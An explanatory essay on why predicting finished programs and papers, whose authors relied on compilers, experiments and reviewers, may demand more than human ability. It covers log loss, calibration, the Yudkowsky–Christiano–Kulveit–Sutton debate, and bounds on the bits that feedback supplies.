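# Predicting finished text whose authors consulted compilers, experiments and reviewers

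## What a finished text leaves out, and what a model must predict

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers collect an enormous amount of writing, from web pages and books to program code and scientific papers. They adjust the program's internal numbers until it is good at assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), given the text so far. A model at this stage is a text predictor, or base model. To make a chatbot or a coding assistant, developers train it further on instructions and on people's preferences.

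Most of the writing a model has to predict is finished text, meaning a program, paper or report without the drafts, failed runs and comments behind it. The authors seldom relied only on what they already knew. Programmers ran their code and fixed what broke, scientists took measurements, and journal reviewers sent manuscripts back with demands. This feedback shaped the text but is usually missing from it. People who study AI disagree about what it takes to predict such text well.

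### Next-token prediction and its penalty

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) illustrates next-word prediction with the words "So long and thanks for". The example model assigns a probability of 44% to "all", 33% to "the", 15% to "your" and 8% to "that". The training text already contains the true next word, so nobody has to label the answer.

The training penalty, log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. The textbook model's loss is −log₂ 0.44, about 1.2 bits, if "all" comes next, and −log₂ 0.08, about 3.6 bits, if "that" does. A token given probability 1 adds zero loss, and the loss on a whole text is the sum over its tokens.

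A model's total log loss on a text, in bits, is also the size of the file when the model is used to compress that text. In the compressor that *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026) describes, a language model supplies the probabilities and a standard coding scheme uses −log₂ p bits for each token in the text, where p is the model's probability for that token. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) states the general result that minimising log loss is equivalent to minimising the length of a lossless encoding. A melting point in a chemistry paper that can't be inferred from the earlier text therefore takes up space in the compressed file, because the decoder can't recover it from the model and the preceding text alone.

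During training, the model predicts each token from the true text before it, even if its earlier predictions were wrong. To generate text, software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This procedure, called sampling, always produces something specific, even when the model spreads its probabilities thinly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

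### Calibration

Without any information about someone's birthday, the best guess on average is to assign a probability of 1/365 to every day, which gives a log loss of about 8.5 bits whatever the true date. This guess is also calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often things happen. Kalai and colleagues borrow an old comparison with a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance, and likewise at every other percentage.

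Log loss pushes a model towards calibration. Suppose a model gives 70% to "yes" on a class of yes-or-no questions where the answer is "yes" only 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.6 × 0.515 + 0.4 × 1.737, or about 1.00 bit per question. Giving 60% instead would lower the loss to 0.97 bits. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that training on log loss should remove errors that are this easy to correct. To check, they sampled many answers to each question, grouped the answers by meaning and compared the share of the most common answer with how often it was right. Across four datasets, base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

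The match disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, and also after developers had trained them by reinforcement learning to follow instructions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar loss in a comparison of six models, where instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and calibration error by 13.1%. Findings about a text predictor's calibration may not apply to the chatbot that developers make from it.

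Calibration alone also doesn't make predictions useful. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can meet their calibration condition by giving every string the same probability, with no knowledge of the language. To achieve low log loss, predictions must be both calibrated and informative.

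### One pass per token

A model computes its probabilities for the next token in a single forward pass, which is one run through the layers of its network. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) treats such a pass as a shallow circuit, a computation with a limited number of sequential steps. A model that first writes T tokens of reasoning gets T passes in sequence, and each can build on what the earlier ones wrote. A model training on a finished text can reuse its work on earlier tokens, but it cannot write notes of its own before predicting the next one, because the text contains only the author's words.

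Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a rough measure of how much a model can do in one pass. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning, and found that systems like GPT-5.5 correctly answered half of the questions that take people roughly three minutes. Redwood attributes most of the progress since GPT-4 to reasoning that models write out, rather than to more reasoning inside a pass. An author, by contrast, may have spent an afternoon on a function or a year on an experiment. The comparison is loose, since the model gets a fresh pass for every token, but it shows how little reasoning can go into predicting each one.

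### Three texts and what stood behind them

A programmer writes a forty-line C function that reads dates from a file and sorts them. The compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, rejects the first five versions, each for a different error: a missing bracket, a variable used before its declaration, a library function called with two arguments instead of three, a text string passed where the function needed a number, and a missing line at the top of the file to load the library. The finished file contains the corrected code, including the call with three arguments, the conversion from text to number and the line that loads the library, but no record of the errors. The programmer added the loading line last, but it comes first in the file, so a model has to predict it before seeing the call that made it necessary.

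A results paragraph from a laboratory paper leaves out more. It might report that a compound slowed the growth of cultured cells by 34% against untreated ones, with twelve dishes in each group. It would omit a pilot run at a dose that killed all the cells, a batch lost to contamination, several hundred readings from a cell counter, the output of a statistics program, and perhaps the author's expectation that the effect would be twice as large. The model has to predict the 34% without seeing the experiment, which the author could not have done either. If the abstract has already given the figure, the model only has to copy it, so the difficult prediction is wherever the figure first appears.

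The third text is a paper that its authors revised after reports from two journal referees. One referee wanted a comparison with an older method and did not believe a causal claim. The other thought the sample too small and asked the authors to drop their last experiment. The published version adds a table and, near the end, a paragraph on limitations. It also replaces "causes" with "is associated with" and omits the last experiment. Readers see neither the reports nor the authors' reply. The added table rests on new measurements, so one outside answer (the referee's demand) led to another (the result of the comparison).

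### Thinking, and being told

Each of these authors also did thinking that they left out of the text. The programmer chose a sorting method, the biologist designed the experiment, and the revised paper's authors worked out which demands to accept. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) describe web text as the compressed outcome of a longer thought process, with research papers as an example. They had the language model GPT-4o-mini add the missing background and reasoning steps to a collection of mathematical web pages, then trained a small model on the expanded pages. It solved 25.4% of the problems in MATH, a standard test of mathematical problem-solving, compared with 5.7% after training on the same pages without the additions.

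That repair works because a capable reader can redo much of an author's thinking from the page. External feedback, meaning any answer the author got from outside their own thinking, can't always be reconstructed this way. A compiler's message follows by fixed rules from the draft and the libraries, so a patient reader who had the draft could work it out by hand. The 34% depended on the cells and can't be derived from anything in the paper. A referee's report is partly predictable, since a colleague who knows the field can often foresee the likely complaints but not which of them these referees will make.

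Feedback also filters out failed attempts. The five broken versions of the date function never left the programmer's machine, and developers of language models often filter code again. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on training a very large open model, describes running a syntax check on source files from GitHub, a site where programmers publish their code, and removing those with compilation or structural errors. A model trained on such a corpus gets few examples of programs that failed these checks.

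The author may be an agent, which is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can issue commands, read the results and try again. Agents now write much finished code, running tests many times as they work. In *COBOL-Coder* (2026), a project on COBOL, an old business programming language, the researchers had GPT-4o repair broken programs. Whenever compilation failed, they gave the program and the compiler's messages back to the model for another attempt. They kept only the programs that compiled and used them, without the messages, to train another model.

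Some developers do train on records of the work itself. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) uses about 74,000 records of agents working on software, including test results and runtime errors. About 18,500 of them ended with all tests passing and 55,500 with failures. Together they contain 3.1 billion tokens, compared with about 10.6 trillion in a different project's general training corpus, described in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). The code portion of that corpus includes raw source files from public repositories, web pages and synthetic material.

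### Inference, simulation or guessing

A model can predict a three-argument function call, a figure of 34% or a softened verb in more than one way, and the dispute is over which of these ways it needs to reach low loss on such text.

Predicting a finished text might require superhuman inference. On this view, the choice of dose, the length of the methods section or the caution of the abstract gives faint evidence of what the authors learned from compilers, experiments or reviewers, and a model that keeps reducing its loss must learn to read that evidence better than any person could. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are predictors not imitators* gives the best-known argument that predicting people's text can be harder than writing it.

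Another possibility is that the model simulates the thing consulted. Its network would contain something that behaves like the compiler, the cell culture or the referee, and the model would run it on what the text so far implies. The pseudonymous writer janus uses "simulator" more loosely, for any model trained with a predictive loss, because repeated sampling from it produces continuations that follow the learned distribution. A model could be a simulator in janus's sense without containing anything that behaves like a compiler.

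Calibrated guessing requires the least of the model. The model learns that compounds in papers like this one usually slow growth, that reported effects cluster in a certain range, and that referees tend to make authors weaken their causal claims. It assigns probabilities to match, but the remaining uncertainty still adds to its loss every time. One model may well use all of these strategies in different places, for example simulating a compiler's simpler rules while guessing at the measurement.

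Whether models predict these texts mainly by inference or by guessing matters for AI safety. Some people hope that a model trained only to predict what people write will stay human-like in its thinking and roughly human in its ability. These texts are a test of that hope, because training rewards the model for getting right what the author could not get right unaided. If models lower their loss here by inferring more than any author could, the training does not limit them to human ability. If they mostly guess, this part of the data does little to push them past it.

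## The argument that this takes more than human ability, and the replies

In April 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, published *GPTs are predictors not imitators* in response to a common belief that a model trained to predict the internet can't become smarter than people, because people wrote the internet. A commenter on the essay recalled skilled Google engineers saying this. Yudkowsky replies mostly with examples of text that is easy to write but very hard to predict.

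### Easy to write, hard to predict

He supposes that somewhere on the internet there is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever made the list picked the primes and multiplied them, which takes a computer almost no time. A model processes each line from left to right, so it has to predict the factors from the product.

Suppose each prime has 1,024 binary digits, a size common in encryption. There are about 2¹⁰¹³ primes of that length, so a model that can't factor the product loses about 1,013 bits on the first prime. A model that can factor it loses one bit, because it doesn't know which prime the author put first. No publicly known method factors numbers this large on existing computers, and Yudkowsky grants that GPT models won't do it either. He argues that predicting a text can still be harder than writing it.

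Another of his examples is a list of hashes, each followed by its plaintext. A hash function turns any input into a scrambled string of fixed length, and cryptographers design it so that nobody can run it backwards. Making such a pair takes one run of the function. If the plaintext is eight random lower-case letters, a model that can't reverse the hash has a loss of 8 × log₂ 26, or about 38 bits, on them. An ordinary program could recover the letters by trying all of the roughly 200 billion combinations, but a model can't do that in one forward pass.

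Yudkowsky concludes from this that, in general, predicting one particular text takes more intelligence than producing a realistic one. He contrasts GPTs with generative adversarial networks, an older design in which one network makes samples and another tries to tell them from real ones. The network making samples could choose any plaintext, hash it and print a correct pair. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, thought this was a poor comparison. He wrote that having to complete a given text convincingly would be even harder for that network than prediction, since a predictor can spread its probability over many answers.

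The essay then discusses results sections of scientific papers, and news stories about events that perhaps no human could have foreseen. These differ from the list of primes because the product completely determines its prime factors, so a clever enough reader could find them, while a paper's methods section only narrows down what the experiment found. Extra intelligence helps predict a results section to the extent that the earlier text contains evidence about the result, and the primes example can't show how much evidence that is.

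Yudkowsky also points to text that people worked on for hours. A person might take an hour to write a verse for a rap battle, while GPT-4 has to predict each word in what he guesses are about 200 serial steps. He argues that training teaches a model to predict which errors people will make, not to be as error-prone as they are, just as an actress who plays someone's mistakes accurately need not be prone to them. He ends with a person making up nonsense words, the last of them "mongo". Five random letters take 23.5 bits to encode, but he imagines a mind that has read the speaker's whole social media history and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%, so that encoding it takes 2.3 bits.

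He concludes from these cases that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being a human, which he calls a "naked mathematical truth". He would therefore be surprised if they ended up thinking the way humans do.

### Text as a projection of the world

A short version of the argument, which Yudkowsky credits to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, is that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow. This looks like a paraphrase, since Sutskever's own word in interviews from that period was "projection". He used it in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, which NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) dates to the day after GPT-4's launch. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he says that text "is actually a projection of the world" and that a network learns some representation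 of the process behind it.

In another interview, transcribed in Coconote's *Ilya Sutskever's Insights on AI Evolution*, he gave as evidence for this that language models trained only on text still represent purple as closer to blue than to red. But colours come up in an enormous number of texts, while the response of one batch of cells to one compound comes up in a single paper. A model can learn the general process from things that many texts describe and still be unable to work out a result that only one paper reports.

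His best-known illustration, from Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), is older than GPT-4. It is a detective novel whose last page is about to name the culprit. A system that had followed the plot closely might narrow the name to two or three. Narrowing eight equally likely suspects to two saves two bits, and a reader can only do that by understanding the story. But a novelist plants clues so that attentive readers have a chance. Scientists writing up an experiment usually try to describe the method in full, and readers may still be unable to predict the result.

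Sutskever had a separate reason for doubting the ceiling. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in 2023 whether next-token prediction could ever do more than match people, he answered that one could ask a good enough model what a person of great insight would do, even if no such person exists. He said the model could extrapolate from the data of regular people, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". This claim doesn't follow from the training penalty, because the training data contains no text by the imaginary person. Whether models extrapolate in this way has to be tested by experiment.

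### Harder than what?

The "naked mathematical truth" drew the most criticism. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, agreed that predicting the internet can take more than human intelligence, but he objected to the comparison with being a human. Brains also work to reduce prediction error, in their case about what the senses will report. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes the neuroscientific theory behind this, predictive coding, in which the brain constantly guesses its next input and corrects itself. Pursued without limit, predicting the senses is as open-ended as predicting text. Kulveit gave the example of a friend who worked on the data behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, a job that required a predictive model of vast numbers of particle collisions.

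Christiano made a similar objection, using evolution instead of the senses. He argued that Yudkowsky had compared perfect performance on one task with ordinary performance on another. Reaching nearly perfect genetic fitness is probably harder than reaching nearly perfect log loss, and matching GPT-4's actual loss is probably much easier than matching humans' actual genetic fitness.

Yudkowsky answered that he was rebutting only the argument that training on human text can't make a model smarter than the text. He agreed that the abstract comparison of the two tasks was false and said he hadn't meant to make it. Another commenter restated the essay's claim as being that the task leaves room above human performance, as chess and calculating digits of pi do. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had meant this.

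Some readers thought this too generous. A later reviewer of *GPTs are predictors not imitators* suspected a motte-and-bailey, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under pressure. The bold claim would be that the GPT task is harder than the task of being a human, and the modest one that being human isn't enough to solve it. The critics are right about the wording, but Yudkowsky needs only the modest claim to argue against a ceiling at human ability, and Kulveit and Christiano both accepted it. As one defender of the essay said, the question is which way training pushes a model that already has human ability, and on text like the list of primes it still pushes towards greater ability.

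### Room for improvement that no one can use

The push may not move a model far. Christiano illustrated this with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA, a widely used scheme that rests on the difficulty of factoring. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. But a program trained on the game would win a third of its rounds, the same as with random play. Christiano thought it pointless to call the program's task very hard.

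A predictor of the opponent's move starts with a log loss of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, per round. A perfect predictor would reach zero, but training would leave the loss at 1.58 bits however long it continued.

Encryption is an extreme case, because cryptographers design it so that partial understanding doesn't help with prediction, whereas it does help with most text. A model that knows a little more pharmacology can narrow the range of likely results for a compound, even if it can't predict the exact figure. So the encryption example proves that a task can require far more ability than training on it produces, but it doesn't show that predicting the results sections of papers is such a task.

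### Where a limited predictor spends its effort

Kulveit's main objection is that neither people nor GPTs have unlimited resources for prediction. Both face a problem of "cognitive economy", the allocation of limited computation to wherever it reduces error most. Knowing what would minimise the loss is therefore little help in predicting what a system will learn. He notes that some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and that one can't infer much about human abilities from that.

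Kulveit divides human errors into systematic and random ones. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process that caused it. A C programmer who habitually types one equals sign where the language needs two will do so again, and a model can learn the habit from other people's code without superhuman insight. Random errors are like the lottery. Kulveit thinks a mind able to assign "mongo" a 20% probability would belong to the realm of gods, and that a very intelligent mind short of that would not waste much effort on a list of nonsense words.

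A newspaper report of a lottery draw illustrates his point. If the draw picks six numbers from 49, there are about 14 million combinations, and every predictor loses 23.7 bits on the winning one if the report has given no hint of it. To a model that can't factor, the digits of a prime factor are as unpredictable as the winning lottery numbers, but more intelligence would help it predict only the factor.

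Another commenter, Ward A, noted that the training loss weighs all text equally, which strengthens the economic argument. In a sentence about a rainy day in Nairobi, people care whether the model knows that Nairobi is the capital of Kenya, but a bit of error on "rainy" adds exactly as much to the loss as a bit of error on "Kenya". So a model has to divide its capacity between the figures in a results section and every conjunction and cliché in the corpus.

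The argument is about the order in which models learn more than about a limit on what they can learn. A small model reduces its loss most by learning grammar and common facts. Once a larger model has learned those, more of its remaining loss comes from harder material, so learning that material becomes worthwhile. Kulveit's point still fully applies to the random part of the loss, which no increase in model size removes.

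### Copying an author's steps

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that GPTs are best thought of as predictors and that in the limit they would become much smarter than people. He wrote that the loss doesn't settle whether a model does its most useful thinking "in order to" predict what a human would say or "via" predicting it. As a test, he suggested asking a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, and then asking it to predict a person reasoning step by step about what will happen. If the second answer is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps that people took, which work for the model for the same reason they worked for people.

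Christiano expected each method to do better in some ways. Direct prediction draws on tacit knowledge of news stories that people lack, while he thought the written steps were more useful for most economically valuable work. A model near the limit would hardly need to copy human steps, though he expected AI to transform the economy well before that. Redwood Research later found that most progress since GPT-4 lies in reasoning that models write out, which fits his emphasis. But developers also train models directly to reason well, so the steps are no longer simply copies of human ones.

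Finished text leaves out the steps that produced it, which makes them harder to copy, though a model can often learn them from textbooks and worked solutions. When part of the answer came from external feedback, there is less reasoning to copy. A biologist's written reasoning about a compound might end with "so we measured it", and a model that imitated that reasoning faithfully would still not have the result of the measurement.

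### Outcomes that come before their causes

A commenter called titotal doubted that minimizing the loss leads to more than human ability. In titotal's example, a future GPT is trained on every chess game between humans and no others. It would learn to model a world champion at his best, which takes a brilliant understanding of chess, but it would still have learned human chess. Stockfish, a program built to win, would beat it easily.

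Tom Shlomi replied that this holds only if a text follows the order of events. A model that predicts each step of a process from the steps before it will do no better than the process. But texts often describe an outcome before the events that led to it. If game records name the winner first, a good enough predictor must work out which moves lead to a win, and a user could get superhuman play by starting a record with "This is a game which white wins". If texts listed the outputs of circuits before their inputs, a perfect predictor could solve any problem whose answer is quick to check. Shlomi didn't expect any real GPT to get that far, but he attributed this to limits in training and design rather than to the loss.

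The list of primes shows how much the order can matter. Suppose a model can multiply and divide but can't factor. If each line gives the primes first, the model loses 1,013 bits on each prime and can then calculate the product without losing any more. If the product comes first, the model loses roughly 2,040 bits on it and another 1,013 on the first prime, then gets the second prime by division. The second order loses about a thousand more bits on the same facts.

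The chess example supports the argument less than it seems to. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a move given that white wins is its ordinary probability times the chance that white wins after it, divided by white's overall chance of winning. If white wins half the time, knowing that white won can at most double the probability of any move. A game has only three possible results, so knowing the result can lower the total loss on the moves by at most 1.58 bits on average. Training does favour learning which moves win, and this doesn't stop at a fixed level of skill, but the effect is slight. Titotal allowed that a future GPT might beat the best humans by recognising what winning games look like, but still expected it to be far less efficient than Stockfish.

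Finished text has many such reversals. An abstract gives the finding before the methods, and a C file includes its library headers before the code that needs them. A model predicting these texts has to infer causes from results, which the author, working forwards, never had to do. As in the chess and prime examples, how much good reasoning improves its predictions depends on how far the outcome narrows down what could have come before it.

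### What a person would say and what would happen

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his part in founding reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn from reward. He rejects the idea that predicting text teaches a model about the world. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, Patel suggested that emulating the internet must require a model of the world. Sutton answered that emulating the internet means mimicking people, who have models of the world. He thinks a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

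This follows from Sutton's view of knowledge. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, sees what follows and adjusts, so the result shows whether it was right. He thinks a language model has no such "ground truth" and doesn't change when something unexpected happens in a conversation. Patel pointed out that a model solving a mathematics problem may abandon a failing approach and start again, but this didn't persuade Sutton. Patel then objected that next-token prediction is exactly a prediction followed by an update on the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not how the world will respond to what the model does.

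In the results section of an honest and competent report, predicting what a person wrote is largely the same as predicting what happened. Training compares the model's probabilities with the next number in the text and adjusts the network accordingly, so the model is trained on the real result, though indirectly.

Sutton is right that learning from experiments second-hand is poorer than running them. A model learning from papers can't rerun an experiment at another dose. It sees only the results people chose to report, so it picks up their rounding and their omission of failures along with the facts. After training, a surprising result changes what the model writes in that conversation but not its weights.

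Sutton makes an exception for mathematics, which he regards as closer to calculation because a system can aim at a proof and work out the consequences of its assumptions. In his view, a system has to learn about the physical world by observing what follows from what. By this distinction, a compiler is closer to mathematics because its rules are fixed, while a system would have to observe a cell culture to learn how it behaves.

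Part of this dispute concerns models trained only on human text, which developers now rarely use on their own. The reviewer who suspected a motte-and-bailey in Yudkowsky's essay also thought the question about such models had lost its practical importance by 2024, because developers were adding synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Patel proposed a combination of this kind, with imitation as the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton thought imitation was the wrong place to start.

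### What Sutskever has said since 2025

Sutskever left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he gave a second interview, which Patel published as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, with Sutskever's statement that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" at the top. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his view that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling, and that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform what AI can do. According to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever*, he described models that do extremely well on tests but are fragile in practice, and he said progress is limited by ideas, not computing power.

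This is a change of emphasis rather than a retraction, since the two views are compatible. In 2023 he was talking about what a model must learn to predict the next token well enough, and in 2025 about what models of the size that companies can build had learned and how far it carried over to new situations. The later view still considerably weakens his earlier hope that models would extrapolate from ordinary people to an imaginary wiser one, because that hope depends on good generalisation.

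### The loss that a real model can remove

Average log loss has two parts. One is the uncertainty that would remain for an ideal predictor that had drawn every possible inference from the earlier text and the training data. The other is a real model's additional loss. The 23.7 bits of loss on a lottery draw are all of the first kind, while the 1.58 bits on encrypted rock-paper-scissors are all of the second, though no program that anyone can train will remove them. Neither loss falls with training, so a plateau in the loss isn't enough to tell which kind remains.

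Yudkowsky's argument proves that the excess doesn't vanish when a model reaches human ability, since people leave a large excess on many texts too. Nothing in the loss stops a model at that level, and the fact that people wrote its training data isn't enough reason to expect it to stay there. The argument doesn't show how large the excess is on finished programs and papers, or how much of it a network can remove in one forward pass per token. Both depend on whether the author consulted a compiler, a referee or an experiment.

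## How many bits the outside world supplied

A text predictor loses some bits because it can't see the feedback the author received, and this loss can be calculated with probability theory. The loss is small for a compiler that only accepts or rejects drafts. For a measurement, it depends on how uncertain the result was beforehand.

### Redrafting until a check passes

The simplest case to analyse is an author who writes a complete program, compiles it, and starts again from scratch if the compiler rejects it, repeating until a draft compiles. Let q(x) be the probability that a given draft is the program x, and let the acceptance rate a be the share of drafts that compile. Only programs that compile are published, and their relative frequencies don't change, so each is the finished text with probability q(x)/a.

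Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, prove that for any language model, keeping only the outputs that pass any pass-or-fail check leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. In their example, a model assigns 100 times as much probability to a sentence saying people first cultivated potatoes in South America as to one saying Africa. If both sentences pass the check, the ratio is still exactly 100.

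Suppose a predictor matches the programmer's drafting habits perfectly but can't distinguish programs that compile from those that don't. If q(x) is the probability that the programmer drafts program x, the predictor's loss on the finished program x is log₂(1/q(x)). A predictor that can also run the compiler has a loss of log₂(a/q(x)), where a is the fraction of drafts that compile. The difference is log₂(1/a) for every x. If a quarter of drafts compile, the first predictor puts three quarters of its probability on programs that never appear. It therefore gives the finished program a quarter of the probability that the second predictor does, and its loss is two bits higher.

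*From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi, 2026) reports how often C programs written by 16 language models compiled on the first attempt. The rates were 92% for the best model and 2.9% for the worst, which serve as realistic extremes. The table sets these rates beside a program on which the predictor's total loss is 3,000 bits. The C files collected from GitHub for *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) average about 7,100 characters, so 3,000 bits on one of them would be roughly 0.4 bits per character.

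| Share of drafts that compile | Average number of drafts | Cost of not knowing the check | Share of a 3,000-bit loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 1.1 | 0.12 bits | 0.004% |
| 25% | 4 | 2 bits | 0.07% |
| 2.9% | 34 | 5.1 bits | 0.17% |

If each draft is accepted with probability a, the author needs 1/a drafts on average. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) points out that the number of tries grows exponentially with the number of bits. Each extra bit doubles the expected number of drafts, so an author who needed a thousand drafts would have added only about ten bits to the predictor's loss.

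### Small in the loss, large in the output

If 25% of an author's drafts compile, a model that learned the compiler's rules perfectly would lower its loss on the finished program by only 0.07%. Learning how programmers name their variables might lower it more. But a model that hasn't learned the compiler's rules produces drafts that fail as often as the author's, so three in four of its programs don't compile. Raising the share that compile from 25% to 50% lowers the loss by one bit, or about 0.03%, and doubles the number of working programs.

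*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) gives a related bound for filters on toxic text. If a filter accepts every document with a probability of at least ε, adding it to a model can't raise the loss per token by more than ln(1/ε) nats divided by the document's length in tokens, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. For an ε of 25% and a document of 1,000 tokens, the limit is 0.002 bits per token. A developer who watched only the loss could easily overlook a filter that rejects most of what the model writes.

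In *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints*, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021) trained a small model on short Python functions from GitHub, after removing any that didn't compile. They checked only the syntax, without running the code. Only 56% of the functions the model then wrote passed the same check.

The formula applies to their model even though nobody knows how people drafted the functions. Every function in the data compiles, so restricting the model to functions that compile would lower its loss by log₂(1/0.56), or 0.84 bits, on each one. When Korbak and colleagues trained the model further towards compilable code, its perplexity (a measure that rises and falls with log loss) on other functions fell only slightly. Kim and colleagues point to one obstacle for ordinary training on texts that have all passed a check: the data contains no failing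 texts marked as failures.

A small reward still adds up over a large corpus, and a model that has already learned the easier regularities may eventually learn the check. Xuyang and colleagues compared code models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The logarithm of a model's score on coding tests fell almost linearly as its loss per character rose, with a correlation of −0.956. One would expect this if success depended on a few decisive bits, because a model that lacks k bits of knowledge about a check passes it with probability 2⁻ᵏ. But Xuyang and colleagues measured loss over everything in a file, so the pattern could have other causes.

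Newer models have higher acceptance rates. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often 15 models wrote correct engineering code in one attempt without running it. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, at 87.1%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 did worst, at 32.9%. These rates correspond to 0.2 and 1.6 bits. The models were solving set tasks, not predicting existing files, so the bit figures give only a rough sense of scale.

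Average pass rates also understate the number of bits supplied. In *Generative Compilation* (2026), GPT 5.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved around 80 of 100 tasks in translating programs from C to Rust without a compiler's help. If every task had an 80% chance of success, the compiler would supply 0.32 bits per task. Suppose instead that a model always solves 80 of the tasks and solves each of the other 20 once in a hundred tries. The compiler would then supply 6.6 bits for each hard task, or an average of 1.3 bits over all 100.

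Real models also have some information about the check's result. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) tested whether a simple classifier could tell passing from failing code using a model's internal activity. The models were diffusion language models, which refine a stretch of text over several rounds instead of writing strictly from left to right. Given one passing and one failing program, the classifier at its best ranked them correctly 68% to 82% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. When the programs differed by a single small edit, such as "<" in place of "<=", it was right 67% to 69% of the time. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) cites earlier findings that defective code has higher entropy than correct code, so even the ordinary loss reflects some of what a check would find.

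### Anticipating the check one token at a time

A compiler checks a complete file, but a predictor has to assign probabilities one token at a time. At each point, the ideal predictor's probabilities depend on the chance that a draft continuing from there would compile. If adding a token raises that chance, the predictor should raise the token's probability by the same factor.

Suppose 60% of first drafts of the date-sorting program begin with the line that loads a library, half of those compile, and no draft without the line does. Then 30% of all drafts compile, so the compiler check supplies 1.74 bits. Drafts with the line are 5/3 as likely to compile as drafts overall (50% compared with 30%), so the ideal predictor raises the line's probability by that factor, from 60% to 100%. This reduces its loss on the first line by 0.74 bits. The remaining bit comes from later tokens, wherever a draft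 could still go wrong.

Even a perfect copy of the compiler inside the network would not be enough to predict finished text, because the predictor also has to search ahead. Kim and colleagues prove that this search can be infeasible even when the check is quick. Their proof uses texts that state a logic puzzle and then propose a solution. The check accepts only correct solutions, so the finished texts never contain an unsolvable puzzle. To match them exactly, a predictor would have to recognise an unsolvable puzzle before reaching any solution. No fast predictor can do that for every puzzle unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve, which few computer scientists believe. The theorem concerns the worst case, and most mistakes in ordinary programs are probably much easier to foresee.

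### Editing a draft instead of replacing it

Authors rarely discard a whole program because of a missing bracket. Most of the models in Kjellberg and colleagues' experiment changed only part of a rejected program before trying again. Repairing drafts produces a different mix of finished texts from starting over.

Suppose half of an author's first drafts are program A and a tenth are program B, both of which compile. The other 40% are a faulty version of B that doesn't. An author who starts over after each failure ends up with A five times as often as B. An author who repairs the fault ends up with each program half the time. For the author who makes repairs, a predictor based only on drafting habits gives A 50% and B 10%, so its average loss is 2.16 bits, compared with 1 bit for the ideal predictor. Of the 1.16-bit gap, 0.74 bits come from leaving out the compiler check and 0.42 from leaving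 out the author's repairs.

The proof by Kim and colleagues splits the gap in the same way. Whatever procedure an author follows, if the finished text always passes, the gap for a predictor based only on first drafts is log₂(1/a) plus a second term that is never negative, so it is at least log₂(1/a). A trained model can do better because it is trained on many finished texts and can learn that B is common without any examples of repairs.

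### Answers that steer the author

Feedback often shapes the next attempt as well as rejecting the last one. A programmer sees that a test failed and tries another algorithm, or a chemist sees no reaction and raises the temperature. Let X be the finished text, F the feedback, and C everything the predictor can already see. Seeing F would lower the best possible loss on X by an average of I(X;F|C) bits, the mutual information between X and F given C.

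*Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) shows why mutual information is a natural measure of how much a hint helps someone predict an outcome. The paper requires only that processing the outcome into an equally informative form should not make the hint more helpful. With three or more possible outcomes, the hint's benefit must then equal its mutual information with the outcome, up to a choice of unit.

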